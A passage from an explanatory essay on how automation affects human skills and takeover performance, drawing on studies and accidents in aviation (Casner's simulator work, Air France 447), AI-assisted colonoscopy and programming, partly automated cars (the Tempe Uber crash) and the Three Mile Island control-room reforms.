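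A stronger study would test short-haul pilots just before they moved to long-haul and again a year later, alongside colleagues who stayed on short-haul. Everyone would fly the same simulator both times. Airlines already have the simulators and move pilots between fleets, so the main obstacle is probably that neither airlines nor pilots would want bad results made public.

### Navigation and diagnosis

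In the best-known experiment on forgetting how to fly, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to a good standard, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had forgotten much of the procedural and mental work. Airline pilots differ because they keep flying and can follow what the automation does. Casner and colleagues tested whether watching the automation is enough to preserve the cognitive skills.

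The 16 pilots in the study averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They used a full 747 simulator at NASA to fly arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (climbing away without landing) at Memphis, where most had never flown. A copilot working for the experimenters did what the pilots asked but gave no advice.

With the autopilot and flight director off, the pilots flew reasonably well. During the arrival they missed 7 of 48 speed targets by more than 10 knots, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, and 5 of 48 altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with 1 on autopilot. Neither difference was significant, though 16 pilots are too few to rule out a modest decline. Oddly, the pilots did worst with partial automation. When climbing away from a missed approach, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while steering by the flight director with the autothrottle managing the power, but only 2 of 32 when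 they did everything by hand. There had been a hint of the same problem during the arrival, and Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle worked with the autopilot off. The pilot of Asiana 214 made an error for the same reason.

Navigation went much worse. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to find their way by radio beacons and a paper chart. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But 7 were miles off in judging where to abandon the landing, 6 then flew the wrong heading, and 3 descended below the minimum altitude. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and never descended to it. Only one of the 16 pilots made none of these errors.

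The experimenters then made some instruments fail and, without telling the pilots, disabled the system that normally reports such faults. Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but fewer took the obvious next step of comparing instruments. When one altimeter began to lag, 5 pilots never compared it with the others in the cockpit, and all 5 strayed from their altitude.

In the hardest case, the experimenters made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.) Eight pilots sorted out the problem after at most two warnings, and the other eight had between 4 and 13. Pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than those who said it did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that such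 training rehearses a few familiar faults, which does not help pilots with an unfamiliar one.

About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56). With only 16 pilots, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. Casner and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skill of navigating. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that pilots whose minds wandered during the test made mistakes because they were distracted, even if their skills were intact.

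The larger gap is that nobody knows how well these pilots navigated by beacon when they did it every day. All 16 said they had trained in it thoroughly, but Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who still worked that way. It is also hard to say which skill survived better when an error in one is 10 knots and an error in the other is three miles. The conclusion is believable because the 1971 experiment, which did have earlier scores, found the same pattern.

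If that pattern is right, the most common form of practice trains the wrong skill. Pilots who turn off the autopilot and steer by the flight director are practicing manual control, which fades slowly. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice in navigating and diagnosing problems, possibly on cheap computer-based simulators, and some flying with the flight director off.

### Air France 447

Haslbeck and Kirchner cite Air France flight 447 as a prominent case of poor manual flying. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent,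 the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections.

The pilot flying rolled the aircraft with large, rapid movements and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees in ten seconds, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the report. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, but none of the three recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first bad reading, killing 216 passengers and 12 crew (AeroSafety World, 2012).

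BEA's list of causes begins with the airspeed readings and the inappropriate control inputs. The rest are mostly failures of recognition: the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it, the other copilot was late to see that the flight path was wrong, and nobody identified the approaching stall or the stall itself. An inability to move the controls accurately might explain the first few seconds, but not why three pilots failed to work out what was happening for the next four minutes.

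It is also hard to call this skill *loss*, because the copilots had not trained in manual handling at high altitude. FlightGlobal quotes the report as saying that a lack of training in the delicate handling needed there "amplified" the problem. A small movement of the controls has a larger effect in thin air than near the ground, and airline crews normally leave the cruise to the autopilot. More hand-flown approaches would have given the copilots practice at a different task.

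The BEA attributed the excessive inputs to startle and "the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". This is plausible for the first reaction, but the investigators had to infer it from recordings. Startle can also fit with the training explanation, because pilots are more likely to still perform a response under shock if they have practised it well.

The cockpit's warnings and displays misled the crew. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system rejected the data, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to trigger the warning. The flight director also disappeared and reappeared, and at times it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. BEA's 41 recommendations covered cockpit ergonomics as well as training.

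Casner's simulator study gives some idea of how ordinary pilots cope without a reliable airspeed. Most of them also triggered a stall warning, so it was not unusual that the accident crew did. But 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning. They were at a lower altitude than the accident crew and knew they were in an experiment, so the comparison is imperfect. The accident is good evidence that a crew can lack the skills to take over from automation, but much weaker evidence that automation had eroded those skills.

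### What regulators did

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a notice encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed in April with *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013). Later that year a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots reported on flight deck automation and also called for more attention to manual flying. McKenney, one of the group's co-chairs, writes in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* that abilities pilots once thought of as "typical" had become "basic or reversionary", meaning something to fall back on.

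Upset-recovery training went further than a notice encouraging practice, because it was mandatory. A US rule of November 2013 required airlines to train crews in simulators to recognise and recover from stalls and other loss of control, and gave them until 2019 to comply. Europe introduced similar requirements. This training addresses the Air France problem fairly directly, since it includes recognising a stall, but it concerns the last stage of an emergency, which pilots who keep close track of speed and position should seldom reach.

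In January 2016, three years after the FAA urged more practice in flying by hand, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation published an audit of the agency's efforts. It found that the FAA lacked a good way to know how often airline pilots flew by hand, and had not made sure that airlines gave them enough training in doing so.

The FAA published much longer guidance on managing the flight path in November 2022. EASA revised its own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, in June 2025, and its position differs slightly from the FAA's. EASA notes that the American guidance allows extensive manual flying in normal operations, but says airlines should first assess carefully when this is safe, considering traffic, weather, workload and the crew's experience. They should also use flight data to watch for side effects. EASA's recommendations are still voluntary. It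 reports that some European airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain height.

EASA is cautious because flying by hand takes attention away from everything else, and practice flights carry passengers. Practice is safest in conditions such as good weather and light traffic, but those conditions also make it easiest. Pilots who practise only then may still be unprepared for a failure at night in heavy traffic, which a simulator can reproduce without risk.

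### Has any of it worked?

No direct evidence shows that the campaign for manual flying has improved pilots' skills or prevented accidents. Most of the available evidence describes what airlines say they do. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) is a trade report of a conference talk by Sunjoo Advani, whose company surveyed training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the report gives both numbers). About 30% admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. All the European airlines said they practised manual flying in simulators and on passenger flights.

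Those answers come from people describing their own departments, and the sample is so small that one airline's answer changes the result by more than four percentage points. The comments are more useful because they explain why some pilots avoid flying by hand. Airlines record flight data and flag unusual deviations, and these pilots fear being flagged. EASA recommends using the same kind of monitoring to keep practice safe. To do that without discouraging practice, an airline would have to promise pilots that an untidy but safe approach will not count against them.

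Advani also described a separate analysis of one airline outside Europe, in which 25% to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. He had seen senior instructors struggle to fly straight and level with the flight controls in their most basic mode. This suggests that the problem persisted in 2025, but one airline and some anecdotes can't show whether it had improved or worsened since 2013.

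Accident rates can't soon show whether better training works either. Suppose a region has two loss-of-control accidents a year and better training halves the number. There would be about 10 accidents over the next ten years, compared with 20 over the previous ten. A difference that large could still be chance (*p* ≈ 0.10), and aircraft and procedures would have changed over that time. A simulator trial would be much quicker. An airline could randomly choose half of its long-haul pilots for extra practice and test everyone a year later, including on a fault they had not rehearsed.

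### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers have looked into having fewer pilots in the cockpit. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. EASA commissioned a study of these operations and of flights with only one pilot on board. The study concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show that either kind of flight was as safe as one with two pilots at the controls.

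Air France 447 shows why that is hard. Two pilots were in their seats when the autopilot disconnected, and the captain was back within 90 seconds, yet they could not recover the aircraft. A pilot alone would have had to fly, find the procedure and diagnose the fault with no one to question his first reaction. A colleague asleep in a rest area might well need more than 90 seconds to arrive and understand the situation.

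### Deskilling among people who use AI

The most discussed evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they used AI for some examinations, and in the 648 they did without it, the rate was 22.4%.

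The fall of 6 percentage points is larger than chance would easily produce, and a missed adenoma can be fatal. But the study compares two periods, and AI was not the only thing that changed between them. The centres carried out nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in that period, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first. Their own skill may have dropped, with AI making up part of the loss. It is equally possible that something else, such as haste or healthier patients, lowered all the figures in the second period.

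Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have become used to a prompt showing them where to look, and searched less actively without it. That would be a change of habit, like the wandering attention of Casner's pilots, and a few weeks without AI might reverse it. A study could test this by following the doctors after the system was removed. For patients examined in the meantime, the reason for a missed adenoma makes no difference. The system was also a narrow image detector from 2021, so the result is weak evidence of how fast general-purpose AI assistants affect other skills.

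Someone who learns a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who knew Python but not a particular library, a package of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. All of them used the library to solve programming problems, half with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes, which was not a statistically significant difference.

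Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than the Polish study. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. People need that skill to check the code an assistant writes. Among participants who used the assistant, those who asked it to explain things tended to score better than those who let it do the work. But participants chose their own approach, and more curious programmers may learn more either way.

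The trial covered one short session and a quiz straight afterwards, so it cannot show whether the gap would close over months of ordinary work, or whether these programmers would ever need to know the library without an assistant at hand. The programmers learned less, which calls for a different remedy than losing a skill they already had. A pilot or doctor who has lost a skill needs regular practice, and usually relearns faster than a beginner learns. A beginner has to master the task before the automation takes it over, which takes up an employer's time just when the assistant is supposed to save it.

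Aviation has so far mostly dealt with the easier case, in which people learn a skill before they rely on automation for it. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had first learned to fly by hand and navigate by beacon, and the researchers warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying may not hold if future training puts less weight on those skills. Airline pilots also have to show an examiner regularly that they can fly with some of the automation off. Few programmers have to do anything similar, so an employer may not find out what they never learned until the AI assistant gets something wrong.

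## Taking back control of a partly automated car

Unlike airline pilots, most drivers pass only one test, in a car they steer themselves, and may later buy or rent one that steers for them. SAE International's standard defines six levels of driving automation. Levels 2 and 3 matter most here because they depend on a person taking over. At level 2, the car controls steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when necessary, even if the car gives no warning. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. Researchers call this signal a *takeover request*, and the time it leaves before the car reaches its limit the *time budget*.

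### From the request to the first action

A driver who is reading when the takeover request comes has to notice it, look at the road, get hands and feet to the controls, understand the traffic and act. In 2014 Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler reported that drivers given 5 seconds to take over looked at the road after 0.7 seconds on average and touched the wheel after 1.5.

Drivers can put their hands back on the wheel quickly because the movement is the same whatever is happening on the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites research in which the time people took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations. Drivers take longer to understand the traffic around them because they have to find the other vehicles, judge their speeds and check the blind spot after several minutes of looking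 at something else.

Liang and colleagues define takeover time as ending with the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. A driver can do either without understanding the situation, so a fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one.

### Five seconds or seven

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at up to 120 km/h while they did a visual task on a screen. The experimenters had told them that the system was flawless and would alert them if they needed to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed a crash in their lane. The car sounded a tone at that moment, either 5 or 7 seconds before it would hit the wreck.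 The next lane was free. Another group drove the same route by hand and got no warning tone.

| Average | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

People who had 7 seconds instead of 5 braked about one second later, which left them about one more second for the manoeuvre. Even with 7 seconds, people coming from automation manoeuvred more violently, as measured by peak acceleration from braking and swerving, than people who had been driving by hand and had only 5. Three people in the 5-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both automated groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in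 the blind spot could have caused a second crash.

The evidence that 7 seconds was better than 5 is weaker. The difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups was not significant (*p* = 0.419), and after exclusions the groups had only 13 and 15 people. The comparison with manual driving is stronger, though the manual groups were even smaller, with 8 and 5 people.

Other experiments differ on how much time is enough, partly because they measure different things. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one by Sanghavi and colleagues in which people reacted fastest with 3 seconds but most safely with 7. In another, by Tan and Zhang, situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. A driver may therefore be able to avoid an obstacle well before they fully understand the surrounding traffic.

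### Drivers who are not in a hurry

Many takeovers are routine, such as when the car is about to leave the motorway. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports an experiment in which 26 people in a simulated car either watched the system or read a newspaper until they were asked to take over, without time pressure. Takeovers at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). People who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more.

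The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds but may not have needed that long, since nobody had a reason to rush. But requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so drivers expected them. Someone who hasn't had one for a month may be slower. Eriksson and Stanton mainly worried that designers would take a figure like 7 seconds from emergency experiments and use it for ordinary handovers, where a stressed driver might swerve or brake hard for no reason.

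In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster on average when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request used sound or vibration instead of only a light. Drivers were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, much as the students in the spacecraft experiment were more careful after one failure. Age had no consistent effect.

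Conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread. This makes the average a poor basis for a time budget, because slow drivers are most at risk. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that it used averages, so individuals could have taken much longer, and that it did not assess how well people took over.

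Liang and colleagues report an overall average of 2.72 seconds across 520 takeover cases from the literature. At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second, so the distance before the driver acts is

Typical driver: 27.8 × 2.72 ≈ 76 metres

Slowest driver in the Southampton experiment: 27.8 × 25.7 ≈ 714 metres

If the driver then brakes firmly, at 7 m/s², the car needs another 55 metres to stop. In a planned handover, the 714 metres may be harmless because the automation keeps driving until the driver takes over, but they are dangerous if the automation can already no longer drive safely.

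Real cars may also give much less warning than simulators. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two vehicles reached the limits of their steering systems and drifted out of their lanes. On average, they issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving the lane, or roughly 14 metres at 100 km/h. A driver who waited for it would have had almost no chance of responding in time.

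### What people do while the car drives

In theory, Level 2 avoids the handover problem because the driver never stops watching the road. Steering by hand more or less forces drivers to watch. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) cites research showing that people have to look at the road and correct their steering at least every 3 seconds. Drivers still have to do this when cruise control manages only their speed, but not when the car also steers.

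In their review, people given a task on a screen in the car completed 12% more of it with adaptive cruise control than when driving by hand, and 161% more when the car also steered. Average workload ratings were 43.5 out of 100 for manual driving, 38.6 with cruise control and 22.7 with automated steering as well. Automation could improve situation awareness if drivers were motivated or told to look for things on the road, but worsened it if they did something else.

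A newer meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and included only comparisons of level 2 with manual driving. Workload was practically the same in both (a standardised difference of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15), so supervising a car may be about as much work as driving it. The earlier review found a larger reduction in workload, partly because it relied on ratings, mostly from simulators, and included systems that drivers did not have to supervise. Vasta and Biondi also used physiological measures and reaction times, and about half of their studies took place on real roads.

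But drivers looked away from the road more at level 2, a moderate difference of 0.51. Some of these glances went to the instrument panel, which a driver supervising the automation has reason to check, but glances to other places off the road also increased. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in these results.

The evidence on side tasks such as texting is less clear. The overall increase was small (0.28) and came mainly from three simulator samples. On real roads the difference was 0.11 and not significant, and there were signs of publication bias. Averages over a short drive may also miss changes as people get used to the system. Reagan and colleagues followed ten drivers for four weeks and found no overall increase in side tasks at level 2, but the drivers handled their phones more later in the study. Ten people are too few to establish a trend, but this one would worry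 a safety engineer most, because drivers become that comfortable only after a system has worked well for a long time.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the employee had been looking at her phone.

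The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to then wait for a second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 4 metres away.

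No one could have responded to that warning, but the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about their complacency. The company had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the operator.

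The operator chose to look at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber's safety case depended on one person watching a mostly reliable machine for hours at night, and Uber had good reason to expect lapses, given the research on vigilance. A second employee or regular checks of the video would have cost little compared with the test programme, and wouldn't have depended on the operator's determination to pay attention.

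### Keeping the driver watching

Early level 2 cars often checked for a driver by measuring force on the steering wheel. This detects only hands, and a person can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. Putting the hands back on the wheel is also the quickest part of taking back control. Cameras that track the eyes and head are a better check, but they can't show whether the driver has understood what is in front of the car, just as the students' mouse clicks did not show whether they had taken in the readings.

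Regulators have moved towards such checks. Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union have had to include a system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not the car can steer itself. Above 50 km/h, it must warn a driver who has looked down for about 3.5 seconds, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 97 metres. In the United States, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings in its Autopilot system. Four months later, after further crashes, the road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the recall had been enough.

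Warnings usually escalate from a light to a sound or vibration, and then the car slows down. Starting with a gentle reminder may reduce alarm fatigue, but escalating takes time, so it works better for a driver whose attention has wandered on an empty road than for one who is about to hit something.

Training could help drivers know when to expect trouble. Airlines taught pilots how the automation worked, how it affected their attention and how it changed their job. Drivers could be taught the same things, including that adaptive cruise control may fail to react if the car ahead swerves to reveal a stationary one, and that mud on a sensor can disable it. Many drivers have a lot to learn. Stewart reported in 2018 that 11% of drivers in a survey would consider napping, reading or watching a film while a car's motorway system was on.

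There is some evidence that even brief advice has a lasting effect on how people use these systems. But airline pilots must train repeatedly, whereas people borrow and rent cars without any instruction. Drivers' attention also fades even when they know that it will. Training is most likely to help with specific limits that drivers can recognise on the road, and least likely to keep them alert through an uneventful hour.

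### Handover at level 3

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, sets rules for level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car must check that the driver is available, for example by detecting eye or head movements. When it requests a takeover, it must keep driving and escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. The car must also handle an imminent collision itself, so a driver should not face the choice that Gold's participants did.

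In experiments, most people need less than ten seconds to take over, but a car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in that time. The car must either detect that far ahead that it will reach its limits, or handle the situation until the driver is ready. Some drivers won't respond at all. If drivers took over in time after 99.9% of requests, cars would still have to stop by themselves 1,000 times in every million requests.

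Liang and colleagues propose adapting the time budget to the driver. The car would predict how long the driver needs in the current situation and add a buffer, so a driver with both hands free might get less time than one holding a tablet. They argue that more time helps only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Adapting the budget makes sense for planned handovers, but the prediction has to be right for unusually slow drivers, about whom there is the least data. The car also can't give a driver more time if it has only just detected the problem.

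Some companies decided to skip level 3. Google tested a motorway system on its employees in 2013 and filmed some of them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. It abandoned the system and worked on cars that would not need the passenger to take over. The argument for skipping level 3 is that it encourages people to stop paying attention, then depends on them when the software can't handle a situation. A request to take over may come too late unless the car can handle that situation without them, in which case it hardly needs them.

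This is a strong argument against a level 3 car that gives a few seconds' warning at high speed. It is weaker for slow motorway traffic, the first use Mercedes-Benz offered when it began selling a level 3 system in Germany in 2022. In a traffic jam, the car can shut itself down like the simpler plants Bainbridge had in mind, because it can stop in a few metres and the vehicles behind it are already moving slowly. At 130 km/h, stopping in a live lane could cause a crash, so the car would have to reach the hard shoulder or another safe place without help. A car that can do that reliably is close to level 4, where the system does not rely on anyone to take over.

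## Nuclear control rooms after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the crew at Three Mile Island misread the state of the plant's second reactor and cut back the water that would have saved its core. They had more than two hours to stop a leak by closing a valve, whereas the driver of a partly automated car may have only seconds to take over. The accident brought human factors into American nuclear regulation because the crew had mostly done what their instruments and training suggested.

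### The accident from the control room

The reactor heated water under high pressure, which kept it from boiling. That water passed its heat to the steam generators, whose steam drove a turbine. Just after 4 a.m. the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut itself down within two seconds. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and after eight seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. These responses were automatic and correct. But radioactive decay continued to produce about 6% of the earlier heat, so the core still needed cooling.

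The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the valve's lamp in the control room showed only that the closing signal had been sent. The crew took the lamp to mean that the valve had closed.

The staff also had no instrument that showed how much water covered the core, according to the NRC (the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission). They judged this from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank with steam at the top that controls the pressure. A high level normally meant plenty of water. But the open valve was on top of this tank, and as the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the system was losing water.

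Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. One of them, Edward Frederick, saw its water level rising, and about two and a half minutes after the pumps started, he shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

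The system lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, through the valve and a drain line that the crew used because they thought there was too much water. This averaged 320 gallons a minute, more than three times the reduced injection flow and about a third of the full injection flow. The President's Commission concluded that if the crew had not cut back the injection, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

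The crew had evidence of the leak from early on. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the valve, or another near it, had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor remembered readings of around 200°F in normal operation. He thought the extra heat was left over from when the valve had opened. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm indicated that water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. Later the main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew followed their training and switched the pumps off to protect them, which stopped the forced flow through the core.

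The operators had to notice these signs among more than 100 alarms. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even before the accident. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several gauges went off their scales. Craig Faust, the other operator, said of the alarm panel, "It wasn't giving us any useful information." Eight minutes into the accident, Faust found that two closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag had covered one of their indicator lights. He opened the valves, and the delay had no significant effect on the outcome. But the closed valves gave the crew a second problem while they were still trying to understand the first.

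Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. and stopped the leak, but accounts differ on whose idea it was. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the valve during a conference call. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. By 6:48, as much as two thirds of the core was out of the water.

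Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open there, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well damage the fuel. The President's Commission found that neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had told other plants what operators should do. Since two crews had misread the same pattern, it is hard to blame the accident on one careless crew.

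### What the reforms were meant to fix

The NRC required plants to review their control rooms, and its *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1983) describes the procedure. A team from several disciplines works out what operators must do in an emergency and what information and controls they need to do it. The team then compares these needs with an inventory of the control room to find what is missing, and surveys the layout, alarms and working conditions. At Three Mile Island, this comparison could have shown that operators had no reading of the water level above the core. The designers had never systematically assessed how that control room would work in a serious accident.

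Some of the remedies were cheap, such as paint, tape and labels. Larger changes temporarily reduced safety, because operators who knew an awkward panel well had to relearn it after it was improved. The NRC told plants to weigh this decline against the long-term benefit, and it accepted better training or procedures as a remedy for some faults in the panel.

The second reform was the *safety parameter display*, which gathers the most important readings in one place. It must continuously show whether the chain reaction is under control, whether the core is being cooled, whether the cooling system is intact, how much radioactivity there is, and what conditions are like inside the containment building. The crew at Three Mile Island had most of the evidence they needed, but it was scattered among a hundred alarms. A summary helps with that problem, but not with sensors that are wrong or missing.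 The NRC did not require the display to keep working after an earthquake or the failure of any single part, so it wanted crews to practise both with and without it.

The crew later said they had never met this combination of events in the plant or in simulator training. In *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989), the NRC reports that it had by then required every licensee to have a simulator facility and to train operators in diagnosing malfunctions. A simulator that copies the operators' own plant is better for this than a generic one, because an operator who has learned where a reading is on one panel may look in the wrong place on another. Bainbridge pointed out that faults nobody has foreseen cannot be simulated, but this one could have been foreseen after the Davis-Besse incident.

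The NRC also added a *shift technical adviser*, someone with engineering training who could stand back from the controls and assess the plant as a whole. Two of the three accounts of the backup valve credit somebody from outside the original crew, which gives this idea some support. But the plant's head of technical support, who arrived 45 minutes into the accident, noticed at once that a high level with low pressure was very unusual and still did not work out what was causing it.

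Utilities later wanted to let one person serve as both adviser and senior operator. According to the NRC's reply (1984), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, was concerned that the adviser would lose his independent, "diverse" perspective. The NRC allowed the combined role in 1985. The argument for it is that an adviser who also operates the plant knows it better and has more authority with the crew. But someone who has just decided to cut back the injection of cooling water is in a poor position to question that decision.

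### Procedures that start from symptoms

The most original reform changed the emergency procedures. The older procedures were organised by event, so a crew had to work out what had gone wrong before they could choose the right instructions. At Three Mile Island, the crew never chose the procedure for a loss of coolant because they did not think they were losing any. Even the procedure for a stuck relief valve did not mention that the reactor would lose coolant through the open valve unless somebody closed the backup valve.

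The NRC asked for procedures that would work for many kinds of failure "without the need to diagnose specific events". Crews check the plant's vital functions and restore whichever is in danger. For cooling, a useful symptom is how far the water is below its boiling point, which depends on the pressure:

margin = boiling point at the current pressure − water temperature

Suppose the water stays at 580°F while the pressure falls, and the procedure forbids the crew to cut back injection if the margin is less than 50°F:

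| Pressure (pounds per square inch) | Boiling point | Margin | May the crew cut back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 643°F | 63°F | Yes, if other conditions allow |
| 1,500 | 596°F | 16°F | No |
| 1,300 | 577°F | None, the water boils | No |

A crew can follow this rule without knowing whether a valve has stuck or a pipe has burst. At Three Mile Island, it would also have overridden the operators' fear of a full pressurizer, because a high water level alone would not have justified cutting back the emergency cooling water.

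Symptom-based procedures change the order of work, so that a crew with a wrong explanation can keep the core covered while they look for a better one. The crew still has to notice when a reading is false or when two instructions conflict, and they must eventually find the leak to end the emergency. Bainbridge's objection to drilling operators in written instructions is weaker here, because these instructions give operators time to think.

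It is difficult to say how much each reform contributed to safety, because plants changed their training, equipment, inspections and management in the same decade, and the NRC's ten-year review mainly lists what the agency and industry did. The case for the reforms rests on how closely they address the failures of 1979.

### How the NRC reviews a design

For new plants and major changes to old ones, the NRC applies these lessons by reviewing the whole design process. Its guide, NUREG-0711, has twelve elements. Designers start with problems at earlier plants, decide which functions to automate, analyse the tasks left to people, and work out how many operators those tasks need. They develop the interface, procedures and training after this analysis. This order should keep operators from simply being left with whatever the engineers could not automate. The designers then test the result, and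 the utility monitors performance once the plant is running.

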